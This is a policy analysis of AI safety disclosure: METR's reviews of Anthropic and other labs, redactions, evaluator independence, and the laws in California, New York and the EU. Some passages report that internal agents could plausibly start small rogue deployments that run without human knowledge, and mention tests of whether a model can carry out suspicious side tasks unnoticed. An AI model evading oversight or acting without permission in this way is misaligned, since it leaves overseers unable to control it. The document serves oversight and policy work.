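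Kwa's estimate and Greenblatt's forecast look contradictory, but they measure different things. A simple model that Cotra used after METR's study shows how both could be right. Progress in AI comes from more training compute and from better methods. To find better methods, researchers need both their own labour and computing power for experiments. If these two inputs matter equally, then doubling the labour alone multiplies progress in methods by the square root of two, about 1.4. If methods and training compute had each contributed half of all progress, the overall rate becomes:

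(1 + √2) / 2 ≈ 1.2

A doubling of researchers' output would thus fit within Greenblatt's range.

Cotra worked backwards from METR's finding that overall progress had doubled. With training compute growing as before, methods would have to improve two to three times as fast, which takes roughly four to nine times as much labour. New ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. She therefore put the current gain in labour at perhaps ten times, and noted that this was close to the 12 times in the staff polls.

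The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because Cotra's figure depends heavily on her assumptions, as she says, and the polls were informal. But her calculation shows that an expert can work from a published number even when most of the evidence is missing. She could not do the same for the share of the speed-up due to AI, because Anthropic had redacted METR's reasoning about it.

### The Frontier Risk Report

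METR had tried a different arrangement with four companies at once earlier in the year. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assesses the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally between February 16 and March 16. The main question was whether such agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission.

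Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and answered questions about how it used and monitored them. METR then wrote a private report for each company. The companies decided which parts of their non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report without the rest.

METR concluded that agents at these companies could plausibly have started small rogue deployments, but could not have made them highly robust against efforts to find and stop them. It expected this to change substantially within months.

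The companies had no right to approve the public report. They received a draft a week before publication, and METR made minor changes for accuracy or to add information. This was a clear improvement on earlier arrangements, which had required METR to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for approval. But a few months later, METR still needed OpenAI's approval for its summary on GPT-5.6 Sol.

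METR acknowledged that any company could leave the pilot silently until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Readers therefore can't tell whether another company joined and then left, or why. A company that disliked its private report would have had the strongest reason to leave, so the companies in the public report may look better than the industry as a whole.

The companies could also remove or anonymize any non-public information about themselves in the Frontier Risk Report. METR mentioned a redaction only if it considered the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk. It says nothing else important to those conclusions is missing, but admits that some interesting supporting details were removed without mention. In the November study, METR described every redaction that was important to its conclusions. Readers of that study therefore have a better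 idea of what they are missing, though the Frontier Risk Report may well have lost less evidence.

A reader also learns more about the industry than about any one company, because the report groups four companies together and METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between them. A government deciding which company to inspect first would want those comparisons.

### Cotra's case for publishing the evidence

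In September 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argued that outside investigators should publish as much of the evidence behind their conclusions as they can. Nobody has settled how to measure the risk of losing control of AI, her main concern, so a reviewer's verdict depends on many debatable choices. Cotra accepts that other scientists will have to trust evaluators not to lie, but thinks they shouldn't also have to trust every judgement call evaluators make.

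She expects three benefits. The first is that companies would learn from each other. Competitors find it legally and socially difficult to exchange details in private, so they mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents, which rarely give enough detail to copy a method.

Cotra's argument is stronger for monitoring, alignment training and incidents than for research speed, the subject of METR's November study, its largest investigation. A description of how Anthropic monitors its agents might help a competitor become safer, but a description of how it trains models more efficiently would help the competitor develop models faster. Anthropic cited this competitive harm, and because the study concerned research speed, much of the evidence was bound to be sensitive.

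The second benefit is that scientists outside the companies could help set safety standards. They would suffer from a catastrophe like everyone else, but have less to gain from moving fast than company employees do. The response to the November study gives Cotra's argument some support. Outsiders quickly used the AECI results to revise their forecasts, but had much less to say about bottlenecks, on which METR could show them little.

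Cotra's third reason is that the public could evaluate the reviewers. If a reviewer publishes only a verdict, it is hard for readers to tell careful work from careless work, and a company can safely pick a friendly reviewer. A reviewer who publishes the evidence and methods risks somebody finding a mistake. For example, readers of the November study can question METR's choice of models for the AECI analysis, but they can't question how METR arrived at 80%.

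Cotra concedes that complete openness is impossible, because reviewers have limited time and companies have trade secrets. Her example of good disclosure is METR's August 2026 investigation of a hacking incident involving OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR published an appendix on its methods but not its prompts or code. Cotra thinks a careful reader of the report can interpret the findings about as well as she can. The November study falls well short of that standard.

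Companies can make their evidence more useful even when they can't release all of it. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* responds to a staff survey that Anthropic published. It asks for details that wouldn't tell a competitor how to train a model: the exact question, how long people took to answer, and a precise statement of what Anthropic itself believes, even if the company must redact some of its reasons.

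### Anthropic's alternative

Anthropic proposes to give a few outsiders deep access and have them report to everyone else. The company explains in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help malicious people and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this material and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks. Anthropic wants them to understand its systems nearly as well as it does.

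Six METR employees were the first to receive this kind of access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that they have company equipment and workspace, and that Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings. In *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 describes their access to internal tools as almost equal to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment team, and adds that the company can't veto publication of METR's risk analysis. So Anthropic may be able to remove some of the facts that would make a warning convincing, even though it can't stop METR from publishing one.

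Embedded evaluators are most useful for checking facts. They can find out whether a filter was on, whether an incident happened as the company described it, or whether training discouraged a model from writing about deception. METR's question on that last point had already led Anthropic to correct its first sabotage report. One competent person with access to the records can often settle such questions, and the public loses little by not seeing them.

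A question like how much of Anthropic's progress is due to AI is different, because people with full access still disagree about the answer. Deep access makes METR's opinion better informed, but readers still get only one opinion. Anthropic's proposal therefore answers only part of Cotra's argument. It would help to have a second team examine the same evidence separately, since readers would have more reason to trust the result if the teams agreed and reason to be cautious if they didn't.

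Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and is in early talks with several organizations, including Hugging Face. Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, said that access matters, but so do evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests. An outsider can repeat a test only if the evaluators publish enough about it.

### How independent are the reviewers?

In its October announcement, Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess. METR has a good degree of financial independence from Anthropic. It took no payment from Anthropic for the November study, though it received free use of Anthropic's models, which it needed mostly to analyse data. According to METR's *Updates* page, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months before August 2026, so it could afford to lose one company's free credits. Losing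 access would be a bigger problem, because METR can't do this kind of work without it.

In the Frontier Risk Report, METR writes that its need for good working relationships with companies influenced both the option to leave silently and how hard it resisted redactions. In some cases it left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. Leaving out weak claims is normal editing, but readers may wonder whether METR would have left out equally weak claims that flattered the company. In November, METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticize redactions could affect its future access.

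The critic SE Gyges (2026) thinks these problems are disqualifying, and argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR lacks independence, staff and authority. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some AI company staff. Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who would generally have a conflict of interest if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing.

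A member of METR's team on the November study had been in talks with Anthropic about a job, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. The precaution was sensible, but similar conflicts will probably arise again because AI companies want to hire the people who are best at evaluating AI.

Gyges is right about authority. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. Unlike a bank, which can't remove its supervisor, Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, and it ended the compute check in the middle of the study.

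Gyges goes too far in concluding that METR can't be a meaningful check. METR told the public that Anthropic might already have passed its own warning threshold, which was less reassuring than what Anthropic had published in August. But Amodei had already called for the industry to slow down, so a finding of rapid acceleration also supported the company's public position. A better test of METR as a check would be a finding that Anthropic had neglected its safety work or broken a promise.

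Reviewers are also scarce. Between September 22 and November 5, METR published an evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5, reviews of two sections of Anthropic's risk report, a test of OpenAI's monitoring and the acceleration study. Only the OpenAI test, which a METR employee ran with someone from Redwood Research, concerned a company other than Anthropic. METR has piloted risk assessments with five companies, all of which have given it access and free use of models. If METR has a blind spot, it could affect what the public knows about all five.

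More money won't produce more reviewers quickly, because reviewers need to understand how companies train models and how tests go wrong, and companies have to trust them to keep secrets. In 2026, attackers stole a key METR had for using public models, and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive, but it is an attractive target because it is a small nonprofit that holds secrets from several AI companies.

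### The dismissals at OpenAI

Reviewers also depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

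The three researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the way of communicating with METR, but said that talking to METR was the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that what OpenAI had said about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The two accounts overlap. An employee whose job includes talking to an outside evaluator can still share something that company rules forbid. A company can also enforce its rules more strictly against people whose disclosures it dislikes. An outsider can't tell whether either of these happened without knowing what the researchers shared and what permission they had.

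The case could make reviews less informative even if OpenAI was right. METR's November study relied on interviews as well as data, and employees who aren't sure what they may share will probably say less. A company could reduce this problem by giving its staff written rules on what they may share and letting reviewers report when someone has prevented an employee from answering.

### Requests for the full evidence

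Some people want lawmakers to see what Anthropic removed. The journalist Kelsey Piper suggested that the US Congress subpoena Anthropic. Mowshowitz agreed and thought Congress should ask for the full report and whatever else Anthropic and Amodei know. He would have preferred fewer redactions, but accepted them if Anthropic would not otherwise have allowed the study.

A subpoena might make companies more reluctant to invite reviewers, since lawmakers can learn from a public review what to ask for. But Congress can demand a company's internal documents whether or not METR has read them, so shutting out reviewers would give the company limited protection.

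Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee on business, innovation, science and trade, wrote to Anthropic on November 27 to ask for the unredacted report. Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland refused on December 4. In *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, White (2026) wrote that the company broadly agreed with METR's conclusions but could not give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

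Byrne (2026) replied the same day in a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for a confidential copy by December 11. He recognized the case for keeping commercial secrets out of print, but argued that a company could still show them to a committee in confidence.

Byrne's point is good because Anthropic says it is worried that the information would speed up other developers, and a confidential copy would reach them only if somebody leaked it. Committees do leak. Members of Parliament would also need expert help to interpret training data that METR and Anthropic's researchers found ambiguous. With that help, the committee could at least tell the public whether a second group of readers found METR's conclusions reasonable.

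## Are the reasons for withholding information good ones?

Companies have good reasons to withhold some information, but those reasons rarely apply to the basic facts that readers miss most. A company may need to hide a laboratory protocol or a training method, but it seldom needs to hide how many questions a test had. In 2025 Google and OpenAI mostly avoided the issue by arguing that no report was due because a model was experimental or not at the frontier.

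### Details that could help an attacker

A company that tests whether its model could help someone make biological weapons collects answers to questions an attacker might ask. Publishing those answers could give someone usable instructions, show which steps the model is best at, or draw attention to a method few people had considered. Nobody can take this information back once it is public, so the risk of misuse is the best reason for secrecy.

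This reason for withholding information covers a narrow set of facts, however. The facts McCaslin and colleagues list are detailed instructions for acquiring a weapon or completing a critical part of an attack, and little-known details about particular pathogens. They asked biosecurity experts and people familiar with the companies' tests to flag any STREAM criteria that might expose such facts, then changed or dropped those criteria. They kept the criteria covering sample sizes, baselines and descriptions of elicitation.

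One of their sample texts, a question about genetically modifying a pathogen to make it more dangerous, shows how much information can remain after redaction. The redactions hide the pathogen, the gene and the steps of the protocol, but readers can still see what a good answer has to include, roughly how long the hidden passages are, and that the question is of about average difficulty. This is enough to show that the test requires a detailed plan, and it gives an attacker almost no help.

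The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, makes a similar distinction. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations*, published in March 2025, sorts information by who should see it. The examples in the table are invented.

| Who should see it | Kind of information | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone | General methods, participants' expertise, human baselines, main findings, limitations | "Twelve virologists averaged 45% on our 50 questions" |
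| Trusted experts, other developers, governments | Full threat models, detailed methods and interpretation, details of elicitation | The steps of an attack at which the model would help most |
| The company and those who need the information to act | Specific vulnerabilities, training data, private test questions | A prompt that gets past the filters |

Elicitation is one of two things in the second row that a reviewer needs. Many of the experts the Frontier Model Forum consulted wanted elicitation details made public, but there was no consensus, so the forum suggests publishing only general principles and the hours spent. STREAM asks for much more, including time and computing limits and, if possible, sample prompts. A clever prompt might help an attacker, but the number of attempts or the computing budget would not, so a company can publish those and withhold the prompt.

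The other is the detailed interpretation of results, which is much of what Stein-Perlman found missing from the 2025 reports. A company has reason to hide exactly where its model helps an attacker. But OpenAI could have stated what score would have changed its mind about o3 without explaining how to make anything.

Some experts told the forum that a company should disclose more when it claims its model lacks a dangerous ability. If the claim is true, the details of the model's failures are of little use to an attacker. Readers also need the evidence more, because the company is using the claim to justify weaker protections.

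Secrecy about security is harder to judge. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* accepts that transparency sometimes conflicts with security. A full account of how a company guards its model weights would help a thief, but the company can still describe its security in general terms. Anthropic, for example, included a section on notable security controls in its February 2026 risk report.

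### Trade secrets

Companies spend heavily on training methods and private tests, and would have less reason to do so if competitors could copy them. In its 2025 pilot report, Anthropic redacted commercially sensitive text when disclosure was "not justified by any commensurate public benefit". That rule is reasonable, but the company itself decides whether each redaction meets it.

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR checked Anthropic's reasons for the five redactions in its report on Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic had labelled four of them as protecting intellectual property, but METR found that one of the four contained none, though it was commercially sensitive. METR judged that publishing any of the five passages would have done Anthropic some harm without much improving public understanding of the risk. It thought part of one passage could have been published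 with little harm.

Competition is a good reason to withhold training methods, training data and private test questions. A competitor could do almost nothing with the number of experts in a baseline or whether the filters were on, so competition doesn't justify withholding those facts.

"Commercially sensitive" information includes more than secrets, since an embarrassing test result can hurt sales. McCaslin and colleagues cite the drug company Merck, which obscured worrying data about its painkiller Vioxx for five years before the drug left the market. METR found nothing comparable among Anthropic's redactions, but the Merck case shows why damage to a company's reputation can't justify hiding a safety result.

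### Helping rivals go faster

If publishing a training method lets competitors build stronger models sooner, everyone has less time to make those models safe, so publishing it harms the public as well as the company. Anthropic gave this reason for its November 2026 redactions. This reason applies to training methods and precise measurements of how well they work, but not to biological test results or how often people got past the filters.

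Some facts would help rivals and warn the public at the same time. Anthropic gives an example in its safety framework: in a normal year, computing power might triple and better methods might make it three times as effective, for a combined gain of 9. At double the pace, one year would bring two years' progress:

(3 × 3)² = 81

Someone who knows only the total gain can't tell how much came from better methods, the part that AI researchers inside the company might be speeding up. The company could publish the split without describing any method. Rivals would learn that large gains are possible, which would help them, but they would still have to find the methods.

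*Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on the blog Planned Obsolescence, supports a much more radical answer. It discusses a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, for the United States and China to regulate advanced AI together. Under the proposal, everyone could see anything an AI researcher could see, except model weights, customer data and a little other sensitive information. If other parties disliked a line of research, they could negotiate a ban on it.

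The essay's author worked on METR's Frontier Risk Report. For that report, METR had to show in advance how each question related to the risk of misalignment, which left little room to discover problems nobody had thought of. A friend of the author compared this to checking a building's security by asking the owners whether they knew of any unlocked doors, instead of asking for the blueprints. With open research, outsiders could look for themselves and discuss what they found with anyone.

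The author concedes that this would wipe out much of the companies' intellectual property and cost the United States a large part of its lead over China. It also depends on the agreement, because a company that opened its research alone would only help its rivals. A reader replying to Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI*, which argues for required disclosure, had a similar worry about leaks to other labs and hostile states.

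### The time it takes

Companies write safety reports while preparing a launch, and the people who write them often also run the tests. Demanding longer reports could leave them less time for testing, or produce reports full of mistakes.

Saving time is a weak reason for leaving out basic facts, because the company already has them. Under STREAM, a company mostly has to write down what it did. A company that never tested its model under alternative conditions, or never checked its automatic grader against human graders, can still get full credit by explaining why. McCaslin and colleagues also suggest that outside testers fill in the parts they know best, and they hope their template will save companies time. They have an interest in making their standard look easy, but anyone can check their sample answers.

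Lack of time is a better reason for not doing more work. An uplift study needs participants, supervision and weeks of effort, and a small developer may not have the resources for one. In that case the company can state that it didn't run one. It can also cover several similar models in a single analysis. Anthropic mentions this option in its framework, where it also mentions sparing smaller developers unnecessary work.

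### Does disclosure discourage companies from looking?

A company that has to publish every fault it finds may prefer to find fewer. Suppose a search costs $0.5 million and has a 10% chance of finding a serious fault, and that fixing the fault early saves the company $10 million. The search is worth $1 million on average, so the company does it. If the company must also publish the fault, and the bad publicity costs $6 million, the search is worth less than it costs:

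0.10 × ($10 million − $6 million) = $0.4 million

Now suppose the company must also publish which searches it made, and an obvious gap would cost it $0.3 million in lost trust. Searching is then worth $0.7 million more than not searching, so the company looks again. The figures are invented, but the example shows why a duty to report faults works better when companies must also report what they did to find them.

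Events in 2026 suggest both a benefit and a risk of disclosure. In July, OpenAI disclosed a failure during its testing. Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing the records of its own tests and found incidents that had gone unnoticed since April, according to a letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US House of Representatives. OpenAI's disclosure apparently prompted the review. But Casar's office used Anthropic's answers against it, arguing that nothing in them suggested the company would have caught the incidents on its own.

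In August, Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its biological weapons filters. The Next Web's headline was *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The blogger thezvi was grateful for the August report because Anthropic had revealed alarming facts when it didn't have to. But another company might conclude from the coverage that it is safer not to disclose such problems.

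The worry is therefore serious for incidents and newly found faults. It barely applies to sample sizes, baselines or elicitation, because a company knows those facts as soon as it runs a test.

### Long reports

A long report can hide bad news. *Seeing without knowing* (Ananny and Crawford, 2018), a critique of transparency as a way to hold algorithms accountable, describes two ways this happens. An organization may publish so much that it buries the important facts by accident, or it may publish too much on purpose to wear readers out.

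Anthropic's August 2026 risk report was 186 pages long, but specialists managed to work through it. A day after publication, the blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) described the gap in the filters and pointed out that Anthropic had quietly worsened its past risk rating for known chemical and biological weapons because of it. thezvi complained about the length but found almost all of the material new. A few diligent readers can bring a buried fact to everyone else's attention, but only if the company leaves it in the report.

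A report's length is a good reason to cut repetition and pages of ordinary performance scores. It is also a reason to put every changed conclusion on the first page. It doesn't justify leaving out the only mention of a test's weakness.

### Between publishing and hiding

A company that can't publish something in full has several other options.

| Arrangement | What the reader keeps | What the reader loses |
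| --- | --- | --- |
| Marked redaction with a reason | Most of the argument, and the location of each gap | The hidden evidence |
| Summary | The finding and a rough idea of its strength | The means to check it |
| Disclosure to governments or vetted experts | A second opinion, if the experts may publish one | The evidence, and any say in who checks it |
| Delayed publication | A later check on the company's record | Any influence on the release |

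Marked redactions are most useful when someone independent has read the hidden text. METR asks how much is missing and of what kind, whether the stated reason is right, whether the company has balanced its interests fairly against the public's, and whether the missing text matters to any of METR's disagreements with the report. Without such a reviewer, readers can judge a redaction only by its label. The contents page of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report lists one item only as "Appendix redacted", so readers can't even tell what it was about.

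Redaction marks also show only where the company removed something it had written. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had scanned its training tasks for incentives to seek power, and told METR privately that the scan had failed for 4% of them. It also told METR about problems with a test of whether the model could carry out suspicious side tasks unnoticed. Neither fact was in the report, so no redaction showed that it was missing. METR published both, but didn't assess whether Anthropic should have included them.

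The Next Web reports that Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, then asked whether the draft of the company's August report misrepresented, omitted or over-redacted anything. The review took 24 minutes and opened with a statement of the model's conflict of interest. A check like this is quick and can cover more documents than a person could read, but the public has little reason to treat it as independent.

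Private disclosure can leave the public with no information. The Frontier Model Forum describes voluntary briefings in which a company tells a government about a new ability or early test results, on terms the two agree. Readers may never learn that a briefing took place. Anthropic plans to identify the most worrying routes to new biological and chemical weapons and share them with policymakers. This is a sensible use of private disclosure because the details could be dangerous for years. If the recipient makes a public statement, as STREAM recommends, readers at least know that someone outside the company has looked at the information.

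Publishing after a delay works better for some secrets than for others. The Frontier Model Forum suggests sharing details of a vulnerability more widely once the company has fixed it, or after a set period such as 12 months. A training method also loses much of its commercial value as rivals catch up. But instructions for enhancing a pathogen stay dangerous however long the company waits. Delay also doesn't help people deciding whether to use a model, because the company will probably have replaced it within a year.

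### Is more publication the right remedy?

Some critics think the demand for more information is premature. In *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*, Allison-Hope and Wallace (2026) argue that a company should first ask who will read a report and what decision it will help them make. Benchmark scores may help a researcher or a customer, but probably mean little to an investor, who might need to know which executive is responsible for risk. Both writers come from corporate sustainability reporting. Wallace works for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, which is also a client of Allison-Hope's, and the article promotes its draft disclosure recommendations.

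Their approach would improve many safety reports, because a single document can't serve an investor and a virologist equally well. It isn't an argument for publishing less. They borrow the accounting concept of material information, meaning facts whose omission could reasonably be expected to influence a reader's decision. By that standard, Anthropic should have told the public in August that it might already have doubled its pace of progress, since a government deciding whether to step in would want to know. The weakness is that somebody has to decide what is material, and if the company alone decides, it has the same discretion as before.

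*Transparent to whom* (2018) goes further and concludes that nobody can hold an algorithm accountable without a critical audience. That audience is small for safety reports. Even a perfect account of a virology test is wasted if nobody outside the company has the expertise and time to question it, so funding independent reviewers may achieve more than adding 50 pages to the report.

*Seeing without knowing* lists ten limits of transparency, and several apply here. People can see a system without understanding it, and even its builders may not be able to explain what it does. A disclosure describes a system at one moment, and the system keeps changing afterward. The article mainly covers efforts to look inside algorithms, and it recommends studying how algorithms work together with the people and institutions around them. METR takes a similar approach when it asks how companies use and monitor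 their own agents.

The article's most serious objection is that exposure changes little if the organization can ignore it and nobody else can act on what it reveals. Readers of Google's late reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, could not delay a model that was already on sale.

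## What does the law require companies to show?

The law now requires the largest AI developers to report on severe risks by the time they release a model, but the public is entitled to little more than a summary. The EU's rules have applied since August 2, 2025, and California's since January 1, 2026. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. All four address late and missing reports more than thin ones.

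### California's SB 53

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an AI bill called SB 1047 and asked a group of experts for advice. They recommended an approach called "trust but verify" in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), and lawmakers wrote SB 53, a less strict bill than SB 1047, to put it into practice. An analysis by the California Assembly describes SB 53 as "very light-touch". Lawmakers had dropped a plan for independent audits starting in 2030.

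The text, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Later fine-tuning counts towards the total. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for each token of text, so a model with a trillion parameters would reach the limit after about 17 trillion tokens:

6 × 10¹² × 1.7 × 10¹³ ≈ 10²⁶

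Many companies keep these figures secret, so outsiders often can't tell whether the law covers a model. The state's Department of Technology must consider this problem when it recommends changes to the definitions. Its first recommendations are due by January 2027.

The main duties fall on "large" developers, those with revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

| What the company must provide | Who must provide it | When | Who sees it |
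| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic facts, such as release date, languages and intended uses | All covered developers | By release | Public |
| Summaries of risk assessments, their results, the role of outside evaluators and other steps taken under the framework | Large developers | By release | Public |
| Frontier safety framework | Large developers | Yearly review; material changes published within 30 days | Public |
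| Summary of risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses | State Office of Emergency Services |
| Report of a critical safety incident | All covered developers | Within 15 days | State Office of Emergency Services |

A company can put the public items in an ordinary model card. The summaries need only cover "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable risk that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in one incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things: giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading human control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal uses a model for a cyberattack and supervises each step, a company could argue that the law doesn't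 cover the risk because a human oversaw the attack.

The quarterly summaries of internal use are exempt from public records requests. They may also come too late to be useful. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, and a period like that could fall entirely between two summaries.

Companies may make redactions needed to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe the "character and justification" of each redaction, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full text for five years. These rules resemble the standard METR applied to Anthropic's redactions. But they matter less than they seem to because the law requires only summaries, and a company can leave an awkward result out of a summary without making a redaction it would have to describe.

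The Attorney General can sue a large developer for failing to publish a required document or report an incident, for making a materially false or misleading statement, or for failing to follow its own framework. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company in this group and 0.001% for one with $100 billion in revenue.

The ban on misleading statements could help readers more than the duty to publish summaries, but it doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. Anthropic's public statement in August 2026 that AI had not yet doubled its pace of progress would be a hard case. The statement left out Anthropic's view that the pace might have more than doubled, but it matched the company's best guess, so a good-faith defence would probably succeed.

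SB 53 also protects employees responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a serious danger or a violation to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. The list doesn't include outside evaluators such as METR, so the law doesn't explicitly protect the kind of conversation at issue when OpenAI fired three safety researchers.

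### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, and an amendment on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text (New York State Senate, *An Act to amend the general business law*, 2026) copies California's thresholds, public summaries and redaction rules almost word for word. Some legal guides give different figures. For example, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) lists a minimum of $100 million in computing costs and a 100-person threshold for New York, but neither is in the amended text.

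New York's law is stricter than California's in several ways. Companies must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, and a repeat violation can cost up to $3 million. A new office in the Department of Financial Services must agree to any alternative schedule for summaries of internal use, while companies in California set their own. But the final New York law omits the third-party audits and whistleblower protections in earlier drafts, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

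The most promising difference for readers of safety reports is that the New York office can consider further publication requirements. Without waiting for a new law, it could perhaps require companies to state how many questions a test had, which protections were on and where the human baseline came from.

### The EU's AI Act and Code of Practice

In the EU, most of the evidence goes to a regulator. Under the AI Act, companies that provide general-purpose models must keep technical documentation, including test results, and give it to the European Commission's AI Office on request. Stricter duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Providers of these models must test and secure them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. They must publish a summary of the training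 data, but the Act doesn't require a public safety report.

The details are in the Code of Practice, a voluntary document from July 2025 that companies can follow to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories agree to write a Model Report, which includes:

- a description of the model and its behaviour;
- the reasons the company considers the risk acceptable, and the conditions under which those reasons would no longer hold;
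- test results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation;
- any reports from independent evaluators, or an explanation of why there were none.

The AI Office should therefore get sample questions and a full account of what would change the company's conclusion, neither of which Reed and colleagues found in the 2025 reports. It receives the Model Report without redactions, unless national security laws require them. The public gets a summary without commercially sensitive details, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The AI Office may therefore be able to check conclusions that outside experts can't.

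Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral signed the whole Code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. None of the large Chinese developers was among the first signatories. Companies that don't sign must still comply with the Act and show in some other way that they do.

The Commission gained enforcement powers over these models on August 2, 2026, a year after the duties took effect. It can demand documents, test a model itself, restrict or withdraw it, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with annual revenue of $100 billion, the maximum is $3 billion, or 3,000 times California's limit for a single violation. Companies have until August 2027 to comply for models already on the market before August 2025.

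### Would these laws have produced a checkable report on Gemini 2.5 Pro?

All of these laws came too late to cover the release of Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025. If they had been in force, they would probably have led to an earlier report, but not one the public could check.

| Rules | Latest date for the report | Who would have received it | Could they have checked the conclusion? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
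| California or New York | March 25 | The public | Only if Google had published more than the law requires |
| EU Code of Practice | March 25 for an interim report, April 15 for the full one | AI Office | Probably |
| None (what happened) | First card on April 16, dangerous capability results on April 28 | The public | Only in part |

The April 15 date comes from a rule in the Code that lets a company acting in good faith deliver the full Model Report up to 15 business days late. The company must still explain on the day of release why it considers the risk acceptable. The Code sets no deadline for the public summary.

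Google would have had several arguments against the March 25 deadline in California. The first is that the definition of "deploy" excludes giving a model to others for "the primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it. That argument might have worked for a small test group, but Google would have struggled to persuade a court that it gave hundreds of millions of free users an "experimental" model mainly to evaluate it.

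Google might also have argued that the model was below 10²⁶ operations. It hasn't published the figure, so outsiders couldn't have contradicted it.

A stronger third argument would have been that SB 53 requires companies to summarize the assessments they make under their own frameworks, but doesn't require new tests for every release. On March 25 Google could perhaps have published a paragraph explaining why its tests of Gemini 2.0 also covered the new model, and saying that further tests were under way. It would have been useful for readers to learn that the results were missing, but they still wouldn't have had them.

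Even with finished tests, Google might have left out the most important finding, the cyberattack alert. The risk may fall outside California's definition if people supervise the attacks. Google would still have had good reason to include the alert, since omitting it could have made the rest of the summary misleading.

Under SB 53, the public would have learned about the alert at most 34 days earlier. The April 28 card would probably have satisfied the law, yet even a later version did poorly on the STREAM checklist.

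### How a company can comply with an uncheckable report

An invented company could cover all four summaries that SB 53 requires in four sentences:

> We assessed the model for biological, cyber and loss-of-control risks under our framework. It remained below all our thresholds. One outside organization took part in the biological assessment. Our safety committee reviewed the results and approved the release.

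If the statements are true, the company has a good case that it complied. A reader learns which risks the company considered and what it concluded, but not what the tests were, how the model scored or what access the outside organization had.

A judge would have little basis for deciding that a summary must include a baseline or a sample question, because the law only encourages companies to follow the industry's best practices when they publish these summaries. A court might still expect more detail, since the law doesn't define "summaries" and lawmakers wrote in its opening section that the public needs "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting".

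SB 53 makes a company's own framework binding, so a precise framework carries more legal risk than a vague one. A company can write its framework so vaguely that almost any result complies. It can also revise an inconvenient rule in the framework before a release, as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

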